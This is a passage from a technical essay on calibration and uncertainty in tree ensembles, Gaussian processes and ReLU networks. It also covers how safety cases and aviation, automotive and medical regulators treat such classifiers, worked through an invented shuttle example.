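Recalibration narrowed some of these gaps. Venn–Abers prediction reduced XGBoost's log loss by 11% or 13% (the paper gives both figures) and TabM's by 21%, but raised CatBoost's by 2%. Part of that increase may come from holding out examples for recalibration, which left fewer for training. Berta and colleagues, however, found that Venn–Abers prediction barely improved on uncorrected probabilities for tabular data with two classes. They selected the best-tuned version of each model, which may have left less to correct.

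Results for problems with more than two classes look similar. In *Beyond IID* (2026), recalibration clearly improved the log loss of tree models and worsened it for only two models, a newer TabPFN and a conventional network called RealMLP. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers by default risk better than CatBoost on 13 of 14 data sets, but good ranking does not imply good calibration.

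None of these large comparisons shows how Gaussian processes would do. Manokhin's list has no Gaussian process, and *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists neither a Gaussian process nor a support vector machine among the methods in the TabArena benchmark. One likely reason for leaving out Gaussian processes is the memory they need. The largest tables have about 50,000 rows, and the standard Gaussian process method needs a 20-gigabyte matrix for a table of that size.

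The evidence for Gaussian processes comes from smaller studies. *Graph and Simplicial Complex Prediction Gaussian Process via the Hodgelet Representations* (2025) compared them with graph neural networks, which take a molecule's atoms and bonds as input. On MUTAG, a small set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the best Gaussian process had a log loss of 0.296, against 0.452 to 0.503 for the networks. This means the Gaussian process gave the true class a probability of 0.74 on average (geometric mean), against 0.60 to 0.64 for the networks. On another set of molecules, all the models were nearly perfect. The Gaussian process's advantage on MUTAG may come partly from its features, which were designed for this kind of data. The comparison also comes from the same paper that proposed the method.

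*TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) comes closer to holding the features fixed. It used networks to turn images and other raw data into lists of numbers, froze the networks and trained different classifiers on the same numbers. TabPFN had the best mean rank for log loss and for calibration error, logistic regression was slightly ahead on accuracy, and tree methods did poorly on accuracy and calibration. After temperature scaling, the other classifiers matched the calibration error of TabPFN without it, but their log loss was still higher. TabPFN's calibration got worse when it received all the numbers rather than a reduced set of 96. Trees may have done badly because they suit features that are meaningful individually, such as age or temperature, while a network's features usually have meaning only in combination.

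### Why ReLU networks become certain far away

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 along almost every straight line away from the origin. The proof rests on the shape of the function. A ReLU is made of two straight pieces, so a network built from ReLUs divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear in each. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, at distance $r$ in direction $u$, the logits are

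$$z_k(ru)=r\,(v_k\cdot u)+a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants for that region. Unless two classes have exactly the same slope $v_k\cdot u$, the largest logit pulls away from the others without limit, and the softmax turns the growing gap into near certainty.

For example, if the gap between the logits of two classes grows by 0.3 per unit of distance, the confidence is 0.95 at a distance of 10 and 0.9999 at 30. With temperature scaling at $T=2$, the confidence still reaches 0.9999, but at a distance of 60. The linear support vector machine has the same problem because its decision function is linear everywhere.

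A second theorem in the same paper covers a classifier whose logits are sums of Gaussian bumps centred on the training examples, with no bias. With $K$ classes, its probabilities all come within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

$$r^2\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is $1/(2\ell^2)$ for a kernel of width $\ell$, and $\alpha$ is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With two classes and $\alpha=100$, both probabilities lie between 0.49 and 0.51 at every input more than 4.2 kernel widths from the data. This classifier does no averaging, so the kernel alone can produce uncertainty far from the data. Averaging adds information about how much of that uncertainty is epistemic.

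The theorem about ReLU networks assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily far from the training data. Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, although Hein and colleagues still constructed noise images that networks classified with high confidence. The theorem applies more directly to measurements. If a broken thermometer reads 400 °C, a tree ensemble gives the same probability as for 40 °C, whereas a ReLU network may well be more certain than it is for any real patient.

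Hein and colleagues also proposed a training method for images. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, and training penalises the network for being confident about them or about any image close to them. The method lowered confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated data sets, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. Unlike the theorem for Gaussian bumps, the method offers no guarantee for kinds of input that the noise does not resemble.

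### What a Bayesian last layer repairs

An ensemble limits overconfidence only if its networks disagree. Far from the training data in a given direction, each network is nearly certain of one class. If four out of five networks favour the same class, the average probability for that class tends to 0.8, but if all five do, it tends to 1.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied a network whose last layer has uncertain weights, with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The earlier layers stay fixed and supply the features. For two classes, they proved that the confidence far from the data can't exceed

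$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. As with the linear Gaussian process, the mean and the standard deviation of the logit grow at the same rate, so their ratio settles down.

If $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is 2 and the smallest variance is 1, the limit is 0.96. If that variance is 0.01, the limit differs from 1 by about $10^{-14}$. The actual confidence can be much lower than the limit, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that it is low enough for a system to abstain. A designer can lower the confidence by assuming a larger prior variance for the weights, but this also lowers it on familiar inputs, as Kristiadi and colleagues point out, and can make the network too cautious there.

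A Laplace approximation is still attractive for a network already in use because it needs no retraining and, with their approximation of the average, does not move the decision boundary between two classes. The proof covers only two classes, but their experiments suggest that the benefit extends to more.

### When conditions change gradually

Most changes are less extreme than a broken sensor, such as rain, blur or a new camera that may alter every image slightly. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of network uncertainty methods under such shifts. According to Minderer and colleagues, it found that accuracy and calibration both worsen as the shift grows, and that methods that improve calibration on familiar data do not necessarily do so on shifted data.

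Minderer and colleagues found that calibration declined more slowly on corrupted images in newer families of networks. Networks that were both accurate and well calibrated on ordinary images tended to remain so on corrupted ones. Within a family, larger networks were often slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but better calibrated on strongly corrupted ones.

Hekler and colleagues tested older and newer networks on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet, most of them made by applying 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The older networks became more overconfident as the corruption increased, while the calibration error of the newer ones fell. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

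This improvement comes from two errors that offset each other. Suppose a network is 86% accurate with an average confidence of 77%, and fog lowers these to 70% and 68%. The gap shrinks from nine points to two, although the network now makes more than twice as many mistakes. If temperature scaling had first raised the average confidence to 86%, fog might have lowered it to 77%, seven points above the 70% accuracy.

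Hekler and colleagues observed this side effect in the network EVA. Temperature scaling on ordinary images raised its calibration error by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. The other recalibration methods also worsened EVA's calibration at these levels. Engineers who expect fog should therefore include foggy images in the held-out data or also check the uncorrected probabilities.

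The two recent studies didn't include kernel machines or trees, so they can't show which family performs better under shift. The hospital data described earlier offer one direct comparison, in which forests and plain neural networks both drifted less than most regressions.

### Gaussian processes on network features

A hybrid can combine a network's features with a Gaussian process's doubt. Deep kernel learning, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies an ordinary kernel to the output $\phi(x)$ of a network:

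$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Training fits the network and the kernel together. Two photographs of the same car in different light may be far apart as lists of pixels but close in $\phi$, so the classifier can apply what it learned from one to the other.

The weakness is that training shapes $\phi$ only to separate the known classes. For example, a network that distinguishes stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries may need only the share of red in the image, so it can ignore everything else. It then maps a 70 km/h sign with the same share of red as a lorry sign to the same region of feature space as the lorry signs. The Gaussian process has many training examples in that region, so it gives a small variance and a confident answer. Researchers call this feature collapse. It is more serious than the similar problem with engineered features,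 because training discards whatever does not help to separate the known classes.

In 2020, Liu, Lin and colleagues proposed SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) to counter this. Its layers output $x+g(x)$, with a limit on how much $g$ can stretch distances. If $g$ stretches them by at most a factor $c$ below 1, two inputs at distance $d$ are still at least $(1-c)\,d$ apart after the layer, so different inputs can't land on the same point. The last layer is an approximate Gaussian process built from random cosine waves. These waves do not fade far from the data, as the bumps of a relevance vector machine do, so the variance does not vanish there.

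The guaranteed separation can be small. With $c=0.5$ and ten layers, it is $0.5^{10}$, or about a thousandth, of the original distance. The layers preserve distance between the original inputs, which for images means distance between pixel values. This distance can be smaller between two different road signs than between two photographs of the same sign.

Deep kernel learning can also overfit. The marginal likelihood usually discourages overfitting in a Gaussian process with two or three kernel settings, but when it is used to train a whole network, it can favour features that make the training examples look too similar. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk showed in 2021 that the result can be worse than an ordinary network.

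*Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* describes a hybrid model, a Gaussian process built on the features of a standard convolutional network. It had a lower calibration error than Bayesian neural networks on both handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Its error rate was comparable to theirs on the digits but higher on the photographs. The comparison is rough because the figures for the Bayesian networks were read from graphs in another paper.

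### Very wide networks are Gaussian processes

There is also an exact connection between the two kinds of model. Take a network with one layer of $H$ ReLU units and random, independent weights:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}v_h\,\max(0,\;w_h\cdot x)$$

The network's output is a sum of many independent random terms, so it approaches a normal distribution as the number of hidden units $H$ grows. The outputs at several inputs become jointly normal in the same way, so the network becomes a Gaussian process with a kernel determined by its architecture. Neal showed this in the 1990s for one hidden layer, and two groups extended it to deep networks in 2018.

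However, a very wide ReLU network's predicted probability need not return to one half far from the data. Multiplying the input by $r$ multiplies every term in the sum by $r$, so the latent mean grows by a factor of $r$ and the variance by $r^2$. If the mean is 2 and the variance is 1 at some input, the probability there is $\Phi(2/\sqrt2)$, or 0.92. Ten times as far from the origin, it is 0.977, and it barely changes beyond that. A linear kernel behaves the same way, even with exact Bayesian averaging, so the probability far from the data depends on the kernel that the architecture implies.

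The equivalence between infinitely wide networks and Gaussian processes applies to a network before training, or to one that averages over all weights by Bayes' rule, whereas ordinary training produces a single function. A network of normal width also changes its features as it learns, but the kernel of an infinitely wide network is fixed before it receives any data. The equivalence therefore leaves out the feature learning that makes deep networks good at images.

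### When better features outweigh better doubt

Minderer and colleagues weighed accuracy against calibration by comparing two networks of the same family for a system that may abstain at a fixed penalty. One had an error rate eight percentage points lower, and the other had a calibration error 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty as long as the system abstained on no more than 70% of the images. But a difference of 0.009 is small, and a kernel machine's advantage in calibration over a deep network may be larger.

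In an invented case with a larger difference, a kernel classifier is right 80% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.8, while a network is right 95% of the time but always states 0.99. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and handing a case to a person carries a penalty of 0.1. The kernel system hands over every case, for a penalty of 0.1 each. The network answers every case, for an average penalty of 0.05, so it is the better choice despite its overconfidence.

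If handing over a case carries a loss of only 0.02, the kernel system still hands over every case, and its loss is now 0.02 per case. The network keeps answering because its stated risk of 0.01 is below 0.02, so its loss remains 0.05 per case. Recalibration removes this disadvantage, because a network with a stated confidence of 0.95 also hands over. The network's accuracy therefore usually matters more on familiar inputs, since held-out data can correct its confidence.

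The argument for kernel machines is stronger where there are no held-out data for correcting the uncertainty estimates. With a Gaussian kernel, a designer can calculate how far from the training data the model becomes uncertain, and the comparison of SAVer with DeepPoly suggests that proofs about such models are also easier to obtain. This is most useful when the inputs are a few measured quantities, such as speeds and distances, because an input far from the training data then represents an unusual situation. With images, a new object is often close to the training data by the kernel's measure. A network that represents the object as something different may then give a more useful warning, although no theorem guarantees it.

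## What do safety cases and certification rules ask of such a classifier?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a classifier, a robustness proof, a calibration test and an error bound each support a different step of that argument, and none covers the sensors or the data. Regulators are still deciding what evidence they will accept. Most of their documents apply to support vector machines and tree ensembles as well as neural networks, but the international standard on proving robustness covers only neural networks.

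### From the hazard to an error rate

In an invented example, a shuttle carries staff around a private site at up to 10 km/h. A random forest of 25 trees classifies the lane ahead as "clear" or "obstacle". It uses six measurements, such as distance, width and closing speed, which other software computes from radar and camera data. The hazard is that the shuttle hits a person because the forest outputs "clear".

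The permitted error rate depends on how much harm the operator will accept. Suppose the shuttle meets a person in its lane 1,000 times a year, and the operator accepts at most one collision from this cause in 100 years. Then at most one encounter in 100,000 may end in a collision. A forest is unlikely to achieve that alone, so the designers divide the task among three layers:

| Layer | Share of remaining cases it misses | Dangerous encounters left out of 100,000 |
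|---|---|---|
| The forest classifies the lane | 1% | 1,000 |
| A confidence check stops the shuttle when the forest is unsure | 10% | 100 |
| A laser scanner in the bumper cuts the power and brakes hard | 1% | 1 |

Multiplying these rates is valid only if each holds for the cases the earlier layers missed. Heavy fog can blind both a camera and a laser scanner. If fog caused many of the forest's errors and the scanner therefore failed in a fifth of the remaining cases, there would be a collision every five years.

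Testing can hardly rule this out. To show that the scanner fails in at most 1% of the cases that reach it, testers need about 300 such cases without a failure. Only one encounter in 1,000 reaches the scanner, so they would have to observe about 300,000 encounters, as many as they would need to test the whole system directly. Engineers therefore use features of the design, such as separate power supplies and different physical principles, to argue for independence, and they stage difficult encounters.

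The safety case must also state the conditions under which the rates hold, such as daylight, no snow and visibility above 50 metres. Aviation engineers call this description the operational design domain.

### Which evidence supports which step

| Claim | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small measurement errors do not change "obstacle" to "clear" | Exact verification of the forest around each recorded encounter | Errors larger than the verified limits |
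| Any reading outside a sensor's normal range stops the shuttle | Exact verification of the forest and a range check over all such readings | A faulty sensor that reports a normal value |
| When the stated chance of an obstacle is 1%, the true frequency is about 1% | Calibration test on held-out cases, separately for dry weather and rain | Conditions missing from the held-out cases |
| The forest and the check together miss at most 0.1% of people | Binomial bound from independent encounters | Clothing, loads or behaviour that the test did not include |
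| The shuttle stops in time | Brake tests at full load | Worn brakes or ice |

Tree verifiers can prove or disprove the first two claims if the forest is small enough. If a claim is false, they return readings that violate it, and the designers can retrain the forest or add a margin. For a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, a verifier might leave some cases undecided.

The calibration test matters because the confidence check compares the forest's probability with a threshold, here 1%. An uncorrected forest's probability can exceed such a low threshold even on an empty road.

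To support the 0.1% limit at 95% confidence, testers need about 3,000 encounters in which the forest and the check never both miss the person. Even a system with a true rate of 0.01% has only a 74% chance of passing this test, so the designers should aim well below the limit. Collecting 3,000 encounters in normal service would take three years, so the team will probably stage most of them with dummies and volunteers. It then has to show that staged encounters resemble real ones.

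### Stopping when confidence is low

The confidence check catches 90% of the forest's errors, which reduces the share of missed people from 1% to 0.1%. That 90% can be measured only on the forest's errors, and the forest makes about ten in 1,000 encounters. If the check catches nine of them, the true share of errors it misses could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. With 10,000 encounters and 90 of 100 errors caught, the limit falls to about 16%.

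The rate also has to hold in the shuttle's real operating conditions. Suppose the forest misses 5% of people in fog and the check catches only half of these errors. Then 2.5% of people remain undetected, 25 times the rate in clear weather. If 4% of encounters happen in fog, the overall rate almost doubles, from 0.1% to 0.196%.

Errors in fog may be harder to catch because the check relies on the same forest that made them. A check on a classifier's confidence misses errors made with high confidence, so it would have missed most of LogitBoost's errors on the unfamiliar road signs described earlier. A check that uses a different sensor, or compares each measurement with its range in the training data, is less prone to this weakness.

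The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects designers to include such checks. Its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) calls for monitoring that detects inputs outside the stated conditions and for a way to keep the operation safe when they occur. The agency notes that this monitoring can be relatively simple for tables and other inputs with few dimensions, but much more complicated for images. Monitoring can therefore be simpler for the classifiers in the shuttle example, although checking the range of each measurement separately still misses unusual combinations of individually normal values.

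A cautious check also causes needless stops. If the shuttle passes 500 clear stretches a day and the check stops it on 2% of them, it makes ten needless stops a day, and the operator will be tempted to raise the threshold. The digit-classifying forest described earlier would have had to abstain far more often, on more than half of the images, to avoid most of its errors.

A slow shuttle on a private road can respond safely by stopping, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Another system or a pilot must be able to take over in time, and the safety case has to include the failure rate of that handover.

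### What tests and proofs of the model leave out

All the evidence about the forest depends on the data collected. If the team staged its encounters in July, it has no evidence about people in dark winter coats. A larger sample from the same month would tighten the binomial bound but would not supply that evidence. One of the three tasks of MLEAP, a two-year research project sponsored by EASA, was to find methods for judging whether a data set is complete and representative.

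Labelling mistakes can hide a classifier's errors. Suppose labellers overlook two in every 1,000 people in the recordings, usually in poor light, and the forest misses the same ones. The test doesn't count these people as encounters, so the team could correctly calculate an upper limit of 0.1% on the miss rate from its labels while the true rate was about 0.3%. A second team of labellers, or a sensor that the classifier doesn't use, can reveal these omissions if it doesn't fail in the same circumstances.

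Sensors and feature extraction lie outside the verified model. A proof might cover distance errors of up to 0.2 metres, but mud on the radar can cause an error of 2 metres. The software that turns radar and camera data into six measurements can also contain faults. EASA therefore defines the machine-learning component to include both the model and the software that processes the model's inputs and outputs.

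Engineers can apply established verification methods to feature extraction code that they write by hand. Urban and Miné describe how aircraft makers combine several verification tools, each checking something that another assumes. One tool proves that individual C functions meet their specifications, assuming that the program has no invalid memory accesses. The analyser Astrée rules out such accesses, and a verified compiler ensures that the machine code behaves like the source code. A safety case for the shuttle could combine proofs in the same way. One proof would show that the feature software keeps distance errors within 0.2 metres under stated sensor conditions, and the proof for the forest would assume that limit.

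No such specification exists for the step from the physical scene to the raw sensor data, so that part of the argument depends on trials.

### Monitoring in use

After the shuttle enters service, the laser scanner supplies some of the missing labels. Whenever the scanner triggers braking for a person whom the forest and the check both missed, the operator learns of an error. At the permitted rate of 0.1%, this happens about once a year. At that rate, three or more such events would occur in about one year in 12, and five or more in about one year in 270, so five in a year would be strong evidence that something has changed.

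But this alarm is slow. If the true rate doubled, the operator would still see five or more events in only about 5% of years. The team should also track signals that need no labels, such as the distribution of each measurement and how often the confidence check stops the shuttle. A change in these doesn't prove that the classifier has become worse, but it gives the team a reason to collect new labelled encounters before an accident happens.

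EASA's concept paper includes a similar programme, called continuous safety assessment. It also mentions that a model's own uncertainty estimates can be used in the monitoring and so contribute to the safety case.

### What aviation regulators ask for

The concept paper covers supervised learning in depth, so it applies to support vector machines and tree ensembles too. It also sets out initial objectives for unsupervised learning. For supervised learning, EASA will initially accept only components below the two highest assurance levels, A and B, which apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. This limit applies to forests even though they are easier to verify.

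Applicants have to list the sources of uncertainty and classify each as aleatoric or epistemic. They should reduce aleatoric uncertainty as far as practical and allow for whatever remains in the safety assessment. Epistemic uncertainty falls under learning assurance, EASA's term for the planned work that shows a model has learned from suitable data and performs well on new inputs.

If the safety assessment is quantitative, performance measurements must give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure occurs. If the shuttle failed to detect a person in ten of 10,000 encounters, the observed failure rate would be 0.10%, but the designers should use the 95% upper bound of about 0.17%. EASA notes that these error rates are averages and suggests looking for parts of the operating domain where errors cluster. It also acknowledges that relating probabilities in machine learning to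 safety analysis remains difficult.

EASA's concept paper says applicants should show robustness by running test cases that include bad weather, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples. EASA calls formal methods promising for this purpose but considers them limited to "local evaluations". That is too narrow for some of the models discussed here, since a tree verifier can check every reading beyond a sensor's range, and Smith and colleagues proved a bound for Gaussian process classifiers that holds over the whole input space. EASA also expects applicants to need specific methods, such as formal ones, to check that a model keeps its properties when engineers convert it for the aircraft's computer. This check covers differences in rounding between the trained and deployed models.

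These documents are not yet binding rules. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes its requirements as independent of the technology. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

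A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the standard's first release will cover only assurance levels C and D, and the committee planned to publish it in mid-2026. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (August 2026) still cites the 2025 consultation draft. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), regulators will probably recognise the finished standard as a way to comply with the coming rules.

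The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft focuses on the development process instead of the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them. The characteristics include the expected error, a statistical measure of confidence in the output, and sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input does. For a small forest, a verifier can calculate the exact largest change within a stated region of inputs, but the expected error still has to come from test data.

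### Standards for cars, medical devices and other products

A 2021 review by Tambon and colleagues found that no published standard dealt specifically with certifying machine learning. Existing standards for cars and aircraft were designed for programs whose rules are written by people, but a trained model gets its rules from data. ISO 21448, for road vehicles, did cover hazards that arise without a fault. For example, the shuttle's forest could work exactly as trained and still output "clear" for a person on crutches. But according to the review, the standard had no strict criteria for unfamiliar inputs, adversarial examples or uncertainty.

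In January 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI that was still under development when the review mentioned it. It sorts AI technologies by how far existing functional-safety standards can apply to them, so one could argue that a small decision tree needs less special treatment than a deep network. As a technical report, it sets no binding requirements, and ISO and IEC began work on a follow-up technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It covers AI components in general and calls for a safety argument supported by evidence about the data and the model.

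ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal proofs to assess robustness, but only for neural networks. Developers of support vector machines or tree ensembles have no equivalent standard to cite. They can use the verifiers described earlier, which cover these models, but they have the extra work of explaining to the regulator why the chosen method is sound.

Medical regulators also look at the whole device rather than the type of model. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that makers report performance for subgroups of patients and plan how to monitor the device in use. Formal proof of robustness would probably help little with a device like the sepsis test described earlier, because the main doubt is whether its probabilities remain accurate for other hospitals and groups of patients.

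In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, whatever type of model they use. Makers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to achieve robustness, which suits the shuttle's fallback. It does not require calibrated probabilities or formal proofs. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In aviation, the Act's requirements take effect through EASA's own rules, which is the purpose of NPA 2025-07.

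### Precedents

The FAA has already agreed on evidence for one learned function. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company deliberately chose a function at level D, where an error has only minor consequences. Collins described the network's design and operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then recorded the agreed means of compliance in an approved issue paper, which the FAA uses for questions that existing rules do not settle.

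This precedent shows that a regulator can accept a learned function under existing rules, but it would only partly help the shuttle's designers. There, the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation, and the original algorithm can presumably supply a correct answer for any input, so testers can create as many labelled examples as they need. No algorithm can do this for obstacles, because a person has to decide what each recording shows.

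Nuclear power has an older precedent for regulatory review of a kernel method. Plants recalibrate their sensors at regular intervals, even though most have not drifted. In 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted in principle that operators could instead compare each reading with a prediction from other sensors, subject to 14 requirements. The commission's later report NUREG/CR-6895 reviewed methods for making the prediction and calculating its uncertainty. The prediction methods included kernel regression, which averages past readings and gives more weight to those taken in similar conditions.

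Uncertainty in the prediction reduces the drift an operator can tolerate. If a sensor may drift by 2% and the prediction may be wrong by 0.5%, the operator has to act when the difference between the reading and the prediction reaches 1.5%. The same logic applies to a classifier's probability, but the true probability is never observed, so the classifier's estimate can't be checked directly, as the nuclear method's predictions can be using the sensor's recent calibration.

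### Is it better to choose a model that can be checked?

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest that tree ensembles may be more appropriate than neural networks when verifiability is important. Software testing gives another reason to consider trees. Testers usually measure how much of a program their tests have run, but this measurement is of little use for a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve full coverage. A support vector machine has the same problem, because every prediction uses all the support vectors.

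In a forest, each input reaches only one leaf per tree. If 25 trees have eight leaves each, testers can require that at least one test reach each of the 200 leaves. Covering every leaf does not cover every combination of leaves, but a verifier can often examine the combinations that the tests miss.

The main argument against choosing the simpler model is that it may make more mistakes. In Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's collision test, described earlier, the shallowest forest of 25 trees was provably robust on 945 more of the 3,000 test cases than the deepest boosted ensemble. But the forest misclassified 429 cases, while the boosted ensemble misclassified 120. For a system without a second layer of protection, the 309 additional errors would matter more than the additional proofs of robustness.

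A simple model can also look easier to verify because other software has already done the difficult processing. If a large program or a neural network turns camera images into the six measurements, a proof for the forest covers only the last and smallest step. The case for the simple model is stronger when the measurements come from well-understood instruments, such as a radar that reports distance directly. If the two models are then about equally accurate, there is little reason to choose the one that is harder to check.

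When the complex model is much more accurate, a team can use both. A neural network could detect obstacles in camera images while a small forest monitors radar measurements and can stop the shuttle but not start it. A verifier could prove that the forest orders a stop for every radar reading in a stated range, whatever the network outputs. The network would stop the shuttle for people the radar misses, and the network's misses would be dangerous only where the forest also failed to order a stop.
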